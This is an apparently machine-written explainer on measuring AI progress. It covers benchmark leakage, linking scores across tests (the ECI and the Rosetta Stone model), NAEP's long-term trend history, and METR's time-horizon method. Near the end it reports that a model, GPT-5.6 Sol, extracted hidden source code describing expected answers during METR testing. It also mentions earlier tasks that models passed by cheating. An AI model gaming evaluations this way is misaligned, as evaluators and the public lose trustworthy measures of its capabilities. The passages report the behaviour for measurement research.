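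Published scores also give developers something to optimize. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that disparities between developers made it possible to overfit to Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Scores can be inflated even when nobody has seen the questions. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model to a secret suite whose scores have a standard error of 2 points, and announces only the best result. On average, that result will be almost 4 points too high. Evaluators can prevent this by deciding in advance which version counts.

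The most basic way for a secret test to leak is through its use on a closed model. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own computers, but a closed model runs on machines that its developer or a cloud partner controls, so they have to send the questions there. Epoch AI notes that developers' own services often have weaker data-security guarantees than third-party ones, and that evaluators may prefer to avoid them for private benchmarks. With a closed model, they may have no alternative. The answer key stays private, but a developer who kept the questions could pay experts to solve them. Encrypting stored files protects them from web crawlers but doesn't hide the questions from the provider, because the model must receive readable text. Evaluators then depend on the provider's promise not to train on the material, one of the safeguards that *M-GATE* (2026) lists.

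Over ten years, evaluators would send every question to every major developer many times. As a precaution, they could seal part of the suite and use it only every year or two to check the part in regular use. Akhtar and Reuel recommend rotating hidden subsets, which also limits exposure, but scores stay comparable across a rotation only if evaluators use the old and new subsets together for a while.

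Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside audits and public reports had already identified about half of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks that needed repair. A private suite's maintainers would have had to find those faults without that help.

### Tasks that no model can do yet

A fixed suite can last only if some of its tasks are beyond every model at the start. Terminal-Bench 2.1 had no such tasks, because each one was solved by at least one agent when the version came out in May 2026. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 87.4%, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* now labels the benchmark archived.

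The score curve described earlier gives a rough idea of the range a suite needs. If all tasks are equally hard, a rise from 5% to 95% takes about 6 units of log-odds. On OTIS Mock AIME, the best of the scores quoted above rose by 4.9 units in the fourteen months to August 2025. At that pace, scores on the suite would go from 5% to 95% in about 17 months.

To last five years, a fixed suite would have to cover about 21 units of difficulty, for instance in five groups of tasks, each 4 units harder than the one before. Models would begin to make progress on one group as they finished the previous one. But today's best model would have less than a one in ten million chance of solving any given task in the hardest group, so the designers couldn't try out those tasks on an existing model. The units come from a single test, so these figures are only illustrative.

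Staggering the difficulty also makes scores less precise. If the designers divide 500 tasks into five groups by difficulty, only about 100 are informative at any one time, and a score of 50% on those has a standard error of 5 percentage points, compared with about 2 if all 500 were informative. Matching that precision would take five times as many tasks, most of which would not be informative for years.

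Hard tasks are also the most likely to be faulty. Of the 28 that Terminal-Bench repaired, 19 were rated hard and only 2 easy. To show that a task is fair, its authors need a correct solution, which may take an expert days to produce. METR's suite, which a later section covers, orders tasks by how long people take to complete them. The time needed to produce correct solutions limits how far such a scale can extend.

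Open research problems are an alternative for the hardest tasks. They have no known answer to leak, and a computer can check solutions to some of them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about the limits of approximation, in October 2026 and also released a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean. But nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it, and once the solution is public, later models can learn it.

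Designers also can't count on such problems staying open. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. If a designer had picked ten of the hundred at random in June as the hardest tasks in a suite meant to last a decade, on average about three would have been resolved by December. The ten problems would still have recorded an enormous advance, but in a few large steps, and the three resolved problems would be useless for comparing later models.

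Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks that all the latest models had mastered. A long series still needs such easy tasks, as it needs the physics problems dropped from CritPt, to compare new models with older ones and to notice when a new model loses a skill. Evaluators can cover the easy end of the range with little effort by continuing to run retired tests, at least until several models have scores on both the old test and its replacement.

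### A fixed test beside a changing one

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of schoolchildren since 1969, has faced this problem. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) describes how a new contractor redesigned the assessment in the early 1980s but kept testing smaller samples by the old methods. Those samples became the Long-Term Trend assessment, which allows comparisons back to 1971 in reading and 1973 in mathematics. The main assessment adopted new content and new scales in the early 1990s.

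In 1986, a reading test in the newer design showed such a sharp fall in 17-year-olds' estimated performance since 1984 that officials did not believe it. Nine-year-olds had also declined, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported that a panel of experts blamed changes in the test. Pupils had taken it 22 days earlier than in 1984 and had answered more background questions. One panelist, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, argued instead that the decline was real and that a move away from phonics had harmed weaker readers. The majority replied that teaching does not change that fast.

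NAEP tested students again in 1988 to help explain an apparent drop in its 1986 reading scores. Rothman (1990) reports in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that the analysis found only a slight real decline, followed by a recovery. Most of the apparent drop probably arose because the assessors had moved questions from 1984 to different places in the booklets, beside different questions. This change is much like using a new harness for an AI benchmark.

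*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) drew a rule from the episode: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also advised NAEP to use new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Albert Beaton conceded that nobody could follow the rule exactly, and NAEP did not. When it updated the Long-Term Trend in 2004, it ran the old and new procedures side by side. The new procedures included more pupils with disabilities and lowered the average reading score of 9-year-olds by 3 points. The difference was 7 points near the bottom of the distribution and 1 point near the top, so no single correction could join the two trend lines.

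The Long-Term Trend series still produces results. In June 2026, NCES's *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* reported gains for 9-year-olds since 2022 and no change for 13-year-olds. But the series has proved easy to cut, even though federal law requires it to continue. The last test of 17-year-olds was in 2012, according to The Hill's *With student scores flailing, DOGE changes to national tests raise red flags*. In 2025 the governing board dropped the round planned for 2029, as K-12 Dive reported, and the next will not come until 2033. A private AI laboratory or a small institute would have even less to stop it from abandoning an old test when money is short.

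### When the old skills stop mattering

A suite that never changes may keep testing skills that people no longer need. NAEP's 1970 mathematics objectives included computing with a slide rule, and its governing board suspended the long-term trend assessment in science because many of the questions were seriously out of date. Even a question whose answer is still correct can come to measure something different. Haertel notes that a type of problem that pupils once practiced weekly may seem strange to a later generation. Similarly, a programming task that relies on a library from 2024 could become harder for models trained mainly on later versions, even if they are better programmers. Zwick (1992) described the conflict between measuring change and keeping up with the curriculum as one of NAEP's basic dilemmas.

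NAEP's solution was to keep both series. Their trends do not match exactly, which critics have called confusing, but Haertel considers the objection weak because the tests measure different things. The psychologist Lee Cronbach, who helped design NAEP, argued in 1963 that evaluators should also test valued skills that a new curriculum neglects, since otherwise nobody can tell how much pupils have lost.

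An AI evaluator could do the same by testing each new model on a fixed suite, to keep scores comparable over time, and on a current suite that covers the skills that matter now. If scores rose only on the current suite, the evaluator could check whether the fixed one was saturated or progress had moved to other skills. The fixed suite may stay relevant longer for dangerous capabilities. If a government's safeguards depend on models being unable to carry out certain cyberattacks, officials need to know when models become able to, even if newer tests cover other skills.

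## Putting different tests on one scale

Linking joins the results of different tests through models that were scored on more than one of them. It is needed by anyone who runs a fixed suite beside a changing one or has results from retired benchmarks. The sum of gains on the Intelligence Index was a crude form of linking because it treated a point as worth the same in every version. Statistical scales instead give each test its own difficulty and slope.

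### Two tests and a shared model

Suppose that evaluators have run three models on two tests, but only model B has taken both.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not run |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | not run | 50% |

Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test, model C scores 50% on a new one, and model B scores 88% on the old test and 12% on the new one. In log-odds, 50% is 0, 88% is about 2 and 12% is about −2, so B is about 2 units above A, and C is about 2 units above B. If both tests have the same slope, C is about 4 units above A, even though they have the same score. Evaluators could check this by running the missing tests, where A should score about 2% on the new test and C about 98% on the old one.

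If the new test is twice as steep as the old one, the same scores put C only 1 unit above B and 3 above A. A second model that took both tests can help settle which slope is right. A model that scores 95% on the old test, 1 unit above B, should score 27% on the new test if the slopes are equal and 50% if the new test is twice as steep.

Any error in B's scores passes to C, even though C never took the old test. With 100 independent questions per test, random error alone makes the 4-unit distance uncertain by about one unit either way. Contamination is worse because it biases scores in one direction. If B had memorized some old answers and would otherwise have scored 73%, its true lead over A would be 1 unit, and C's would be 3 instead of 4.

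### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this reasoning to 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. Their equation is the logistic curve introduced earlier, with a label for each model m and each benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

As before, C is capability, D is difficulty and α is the slope. A model has the same capability C_m on every benchmark, while each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope.

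The researchers had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They used these to estimate 255 unknowns: one capability per model, and one difficulty and one slope per benchmark. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, predicts all the scores, and adjusts the unknowns to reduce the squared errors plus a small penalty for extreme values. A high score on a hard benchmark raises the estimate of a model's capability, and low scores from strong models raise the estimate of a benchmark's difficulty. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so newer models don't automatically get higher capability estimates.

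Test scores alone don't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty keeps the differences between them the same, so the predictions don't change. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale therefore needs two fixed values, just as Celsius was set by the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

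### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same equation to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it now covers 41 benchmarks. Its two anchors are models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, at 150. If C is a model's capability on the raw scale of the fit,

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

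The 2025 paper's values (1.81 for the June 2024 version of Sonnet, and 2.65 for GPT-5 at the high setting as a stand-in for medium) put GPT-4 at 125. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between Sonnet and GPT-5.

Since the paper, Epoch AI has changed how it fits the curve. Its *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for every unknown instead of a single best one. This version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less influence. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after a correction for random guessing. Epoch AI publishes the average of the plausible values and an interval that holds 90% of them.

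A test's slope determines how much a model's expected score changes with each ECI point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, frontier models would take two and a half years to cross that range on WeirdML and about eleven months on ARC-AGI.

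Epoch AI estimated that pace in September 2026, based on the rise in the best score since September 2024. In its November 11 newsletter, it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. The new record is 24 points above the score of GPT-5, which came out fifteen months earlier. At the usual pace, the gain would have been about 17 or 18 points. The best score has therefore risen more since GPT-5 than it did between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The Intelligence Index, whose highest score fell over the past year, does not show this gain.

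### How far old values move

Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a new score for one model can change the values of others. Epoch AI says that values "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed" and that it may revisit the anchors, but it doesn't say how large the shifts could be. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, a 3-point shift would equal about two and a half months of progress.

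Under this formula, revisions most affect the scores of models far from the anchors. The two anchors never move, because their values are fixed by definition. But suppose new data lead Epoch AI to raise its estimate of the raw distance between them by 10%, and nothing else changes. Each ECI point then represents a larger raw difference, and the lead of Claude Fable 5.2 over GPT-5 shrinks from 24 points to about 22. A model 5 points from an anchor would move by only about half a point. As the frontier moves away from GPT-5, its published scores depend more and more on the estimated distance between two old models.

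The scores also have ordinary statistical uncertainty. In a data table published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, has a score of 153.99 and an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. That interval is as wide as about half a year of progress at the usual pace. The current record is 20 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's score after a year, but part of that difference may be revision because the two numbers come from different fits.

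Taking both values from the same release of the index avoids this problem. Economists keep every past release of GDP figures to study revisions, and an archive of ECI releases would let anyone measure how far each model's value has moved. Epoch AI's code is public, so researchers could also refit the current data with the earlier least-squares method to separate the effect of the new method from the effect of new scores.

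In *The AI progress number*, the newsletter writer datamager describes an index of the same statistical type that instead keeps published scores frozen when new tests are added. On that scale, GPT-5 scores 1,571 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1,900. Frozen scores are convenient for anyone who has written one into a policy, but the maintainer can't correct an early mistake, and the error carries over to every later model linked through the mistaken score. Publishing a frozen series alongside a revised one would show how large such mistakes had become.

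### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index v1 on October 27, 2026, the same day as version 5 of the Intelligence Index. The Progress Index relies on item response theory, a branch of educational statistics that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. The Rosetta Stone model also comes from item response theory.

The Progress Index differs from the ECI mainly in its data. It uses Artificial Analysis' own evaluations, while the ECI combines Epoch AI's tests with outside leaderboards and developers' reports. A single tester can keep settings more consistent, which makes the links between tests more trustworthy, but it has fewer tests and covers a narrower range of skills. The charts in *AI Trends* plot the frontier over time and also track the price, speed or cost per task of models that reach a fixed level of capability, which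 a rebased index can't do.

The chart captions don't list any anchors or indicate whether old values will change as new tests are added, so readers can't yet tell what a one-point gain means. According to the captions, Artificial Analysis plots each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. On the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task. A line through the best settings therefore rises both when models improve and when developers offer more expensive ways to run them. Plotting the best setting is sensible for warning about dangerous capabilities, since a determined user can pay for it, but less suitable for tracking what ordinary users get for their money.

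### Whether one number is enough

All these indexes assume that one number per model can account for its scores on every test. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing the scores their equation predicted with the actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained 81% of the variation on average. But the errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

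Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found the same thing with principal component analysis, a method for finding the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. The main pattern was general capability. The second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", separated models strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from the rest. A single number therefore summarizes capability well, but it is weighted toward whichever skills the current benchmarks emphasize. If maintainers add many hard coding tests, models that specialize in code will rise on the index even if nothing else in the field has changed.

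The single scale fails more clearly when it includes humans. Most humans score almost perfectly on the puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking of the benchmarks by difficulty can fit both. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore gives each model and each human group four abilities. In the logistic curve, it replaces the single capability with a sum of the four, weighted differently for each benchmark. The researchers named the resulting axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and legacy question answering. This version predicted held-out scores much better than the one-axis version.

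In most runs of the fit, the best models had passed every human group on the science axis by August 2026 but were only just reaching the level of skilled generalists on the agentic axis. They had probably passed the average person on fluid intelligence but still trailed experts. The lab cautions that the science result reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do research.

Fitting more axes takes more data, though, and only 6% of the table of scores was filled in. Without further assumptions, repeated runs found different axes. The researchers had to require that experts be at least as good as average people at everything, and favor solutions that placed each new release in a family above its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs reached a second solution, which fits the scores equally well but places the best models below the average person on fluid intelligence. The data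 are enough to show that one axis is too few for comparisons with people, but not yet enough to determine where people belong on four axes.

One compromise for comparing AI models with earlier ones is to keep the general index and add separate indexes for skills that matter on their own. Epoch AI publishes versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model can score, for instance, 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Officials worried about cyberattacks should follow the cybersecurity version, because a specialized model may be very capable in its field despite a low general score. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* goes much further and describes each model by a profile of scores instead of a single total.

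### How strong the links are

To compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model, the ECI has to use models and benchmarks from the years between, because few people run new models on old tests or old models on new ones. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 14 tests for which Epoch relies on developers' own reports, including GSM8K, MMLU and WinoGrande. These old tests place the early models on the scale. Nobody had tested a frontier model on the eight benchmarks that best define the legacy axis in the four-axis study, and the latest results were for models from mid-2024 or earlier.

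Links are also weak at the hard end. When a benchmark is new, most models score near zero, on the flat part of the curve, where many difficulty estimates fit the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimates should become more certain once better models reach the steep part. This is one way a model released today can change the estimate for one released last year.

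Running old tests on today's best models would fill gaps in the table but add little information, because a score of 99% is compatible with almost any high capability. Models that score between about 10% and 90% on both an old and a new test are much more useful for linking the two scales. It would therefore help to test several mid-range models on every new benchmark when it comes out, even though they won't be among the top scorers. Testing half a dozen from different developers would also show whether the link depends on one company's style of training.

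School systems have tried something similar, called vertical scaling, to measure pupils' growth from one grade to the next. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that children's progress has appeared to speed up under one scaling method and slow down under another. Those studies can use hundreds of separate questions and thousands of pupils, whereas the ECI has a few dozen benchmarks, each reduced to a single average, and a few hundred models.

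### Rankings and distances

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This would make it an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, on which equal differences stand for equal amounts. An ordinal scale, such as the finishing order of a race, shows who is ahead but not by how much.

The table below describes five imaginary models. The middle column shows the score that the ECI equation predicts on ARC-AGI. The last column uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb, from the launch of the index, that 5 ECI points roughly correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete about half the time.

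| ECI | Expected ARC-AGI score | Time horizon (first model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 4% | 1 |
| 140 | 25% | 4 |
| 150 | 72% | 16 |
| 160 | 95% | 64 |
| 170 | 99% | 256 |

Every column scores the same models and ranks them in the same order. If one model came out each year, the ECI would show steady progress of 10 points a year. The ARC-AGI column would show a burst followed by near-stagnation, with gains of 21, 47, 23 and 4 points. The time horizon would show steep acceleration, with gains of 3, 12, 48 and 192.

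More test results of the same kind wouldn't show which column has the right spacing. Let f be any increasing function, and give each model a new capability value K = f(C). The equation

score = σ(α(f⁻¹(K) − D))

then predicts exactly the same scores as the original one, because f⁻¹(K) is just C. The even spacing of the ECI comes from a modeling choice: that the scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve in capability, and that these curves differ only in position and steepness. This choice is conventional and convenient, and Epoch AI's claim of linearity depends on it.

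The essay on the missing y-axis compares this to IQ, where test makers convert ranks into a bell curve. The gap between 85 and 100 then equals the gap between 130 and 145 by definition, whatever the actual difference in intelligence. The essay accepts that another reasonable curve would change the broad shape of the ECI trend only a little, and is more concerned about the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Around that time, benchmark makers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, skills at which the new reasoning models excelled. These tests are also about 1.5 times as steep on average as the older ones. If the mix of tests favored the new models' strengths, some of the apparent acceleration could come from the tests.

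WeirdML is a single benchmark and shows no such acceleration, which fits that explanation. METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks do show one. The essay argues that both may share the flaw, since each also joins easier tests to harder and steeper ones, but it describes this argument as far from conclusive. Reasoning models did bring a real advance on many difficult problems, so progress most likely sped up by an amount that the ECI can't measure exactly.

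Statements about order hold up much better than statements about the size of improvements. "The best model today is more capable than GPT-5" and "the frontier has passed the level at 165" remain true under every increasing transformation of the scale, but "models improved more in 2026 than in 2025" might not. An ordinal scale is enough for a decision that depends on reaching a fixed level, provided that the level does not change when the maintainers refit the scale.

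### When the ranking survives and the distances change

Louis Zhu's price index for AI services shows how much can depend on spacing. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, wanted to know how fast AI was getting cheaper at constant quality. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly between January 2025 and July 2026, but the models became much better. To allow for this, Zhu estimated a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores and joined it to 21,024 posted prices. A regression then estimated how much more buyers pay for each extra unit of capability. Leaving out refinements,

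change in quality-adjusted price = change in average price − β × change in average capability,

where prices are in logarithms and β is the extra price per unit of capability.

Ten benchmarks linked the older models to the newer ones on this scale. Zhu was able to test nine of them to see whether they behaved differently for models released in different years, as they might if later models had trained on the questions. Six did. Contamination is a natural explanation, but models from different years also differ in other ways. When Zhu removed the six and estimated everything again, the new capability rankings were almost identical to the old ones, with a correlation of 0.998, but the price index changed considerably.

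Zhu handled errors in the capability estimates in three ways. The first, chosen before the analysis, draws many plausible capability values for each model. The second pulls uncertain estimates toward the average of models that entered the market at the same time. The third uses the estimates without adjusting for error.

| Treatment of errors in capability | Annual price fall, all ten linking benchmarks | Annual price fall, six removed | Difference (log points) |
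|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) | 0.17 |
| Estimates pulled toward the average | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) | 0.40 |
| Errors ignored | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) | 0.51 |

Under the second and third treatments, the removal cut the estimated rate of decline by more than half. Under the first, the drop was small enough to be chance, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.67. Zhu does not know which treatment is right for these data, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The result still refutes a common defense of capability scales, that they rank models in much the same order as some other scale. Zhu's scale passed that test, correlating at 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models, and Zhu remarks that almost any competent measure would.

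The change came mainly from β, the estimated extra price per unit of capability, which fell from 1.00 to 0.48 (ignoring errors) when the six benchmarks were removed. The total capability gain of the models on sale changed little, rising from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. This is reassuring for anyone who uses such a scale only to track the average model over time, but less so for anyone who needs the distance between two particular models, because individual gaps can grow or shrink while the average gain stays the same.

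The ECI uses much of the same data as Zhu, whose benchmark scores came from Epoch AI's collection, and it relies on old public tests for its early years. Developers themselves reported 40% of the scores on Zhu's ten linking benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others. Epoch AI could run the same check by removing suspect benchmarks, refitting the index with both anchors in place, and publishing how much the 24-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 changes.

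## Measuring capability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas the ECI infers difficulty from models' scores. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) after finding that the time experts need strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. The paper suggested that AI agents can often do each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together.

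### From human times to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 4.7. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

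Each model then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and an automatic check marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, β is the slope, and σ is the same logistic function as before. The equation has the same form as the ECI's, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty, but here the difficulty is based on how long people take.

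Suppose a suite has tasks of four lengths, and a model passes these shares of its attempts:

| Human time | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% | 2 |
| 1 hour | 73% | 1 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0 |
| 16 hours | 27% | −1 |

Each fourfold increase in task length lowers the model's log-odds of success by 1. The curve crosses 50% at 4 hours, which is the 50% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39 fourfold steps below 4 hours, which is 4 hours divided by 4^1.39, or about 35 minutes. If a later model does as well on tasks of any length as this one does on tasks a quarter as long, both horizons quadruple, to 16 hours and 2 hours 20 minutes.

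Real results scatter around the curve, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. METR's suite contains about 80 families of similar tasks, and each task from a large family counts for less. To estimate the margin of error, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and attempts and refits the curve to each one.

### What the number means and why designers like it

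A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, although the most common misreading is that the model can work unsupervised for four hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies between four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

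A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at the same time. Debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault, is closer to what METR means by a long task.

Hours appeal to designers because they have a meaning outside any test. A manager who has never heard of SWE-bench knows what a day's work is, and an hour stays the same when METR replaces a task. Unlike test scores, hours also have no upper limit, so if one model has a horizon of one month, a later model can have a horizon of two. The scale also has a true zero, so an analyst can express progress as a ratio, such as a hundredfold increase in the horizon since a given model.

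### The record and its revision

METR's first results, from March 2025, covered models going back to GPT-2 (2019). The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, had a horizon of about an hour.

In January 2026, METR replaced the task suite with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors, or models could easily pass by cheating. The total rose from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to a new harness after testing the same models in both the old one and the new one. On the old tasks, two of five models did significantly better in the old harness, but on the new suite the differences were very small.

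The new version kept its unit, unlike the rebased indexes described earlier, and METR published old and new values for the same models side by side.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
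| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of these changes lie within the old margins of error, but the estimates for the oldest models fell and those for the newer ones rose. The doubling time since 2023 therefore dropped from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR used the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning them. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

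The revision also raised the measured growth in time horizon from the March 2023 GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, from 54-fold on the old suite to 91-fold on the new one. The difference is about three-quarters of a doubling, or a little over three months of progress at the revised pace. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Keeping the unit in hours therefore doesn't fully protect the series from a change of tests, but readers could see the size of the break, which was small compared with the total growth.

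On January 14, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Less than two months later, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

METR extended the suite again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents the results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person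 about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

If a working week is 40 hours and the suites are comparable, the longest horizon has grown almost 700-fold since the GPT-4 of March 2023, which is between nine and ten doublings in three and a half years. An error of a factor of two in either value would change that total by only one doubling. But the same error could hide or double the latest step. The rise from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, for instance, was only slightly more than one doubling.

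### Where the suite runs out

The task suite limits the time horizons METR can measure, even though hours of human work have no upper limit as a unit. None of the tasks in version 1.1 takes people more than 30 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At one doubling every 131 days, the interval spans almost a year of progress.

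The margin of error also omits uncertainty in the human times, which it treats as exact. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Comparing repeated measurements, METR found that 80% of individual times fell within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. The longest times are likely to be overestimates, since overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. METR's rough correction for such errors would cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

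How the curve is fitted also matters more for models whose horizons are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Until March 2026, METR mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%.

The same analysis found that better performance can produce a shorter 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. Under the logistic curve, such failures are extremely unlikely for a strong model, so fitting them flattens the curve. With few very long tasks to constrain the other end, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.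 Anyone who sets a threshold in hours should therefore also check the success rates behind the fitted value.

A handful of tasks can have just as much influence. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems that it solved far more often than Opus 4.5 had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the results legitimate.

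Evaluators must also decide how to detect and treat cheating, and METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on these choices. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) based its capability testing on only five tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly.

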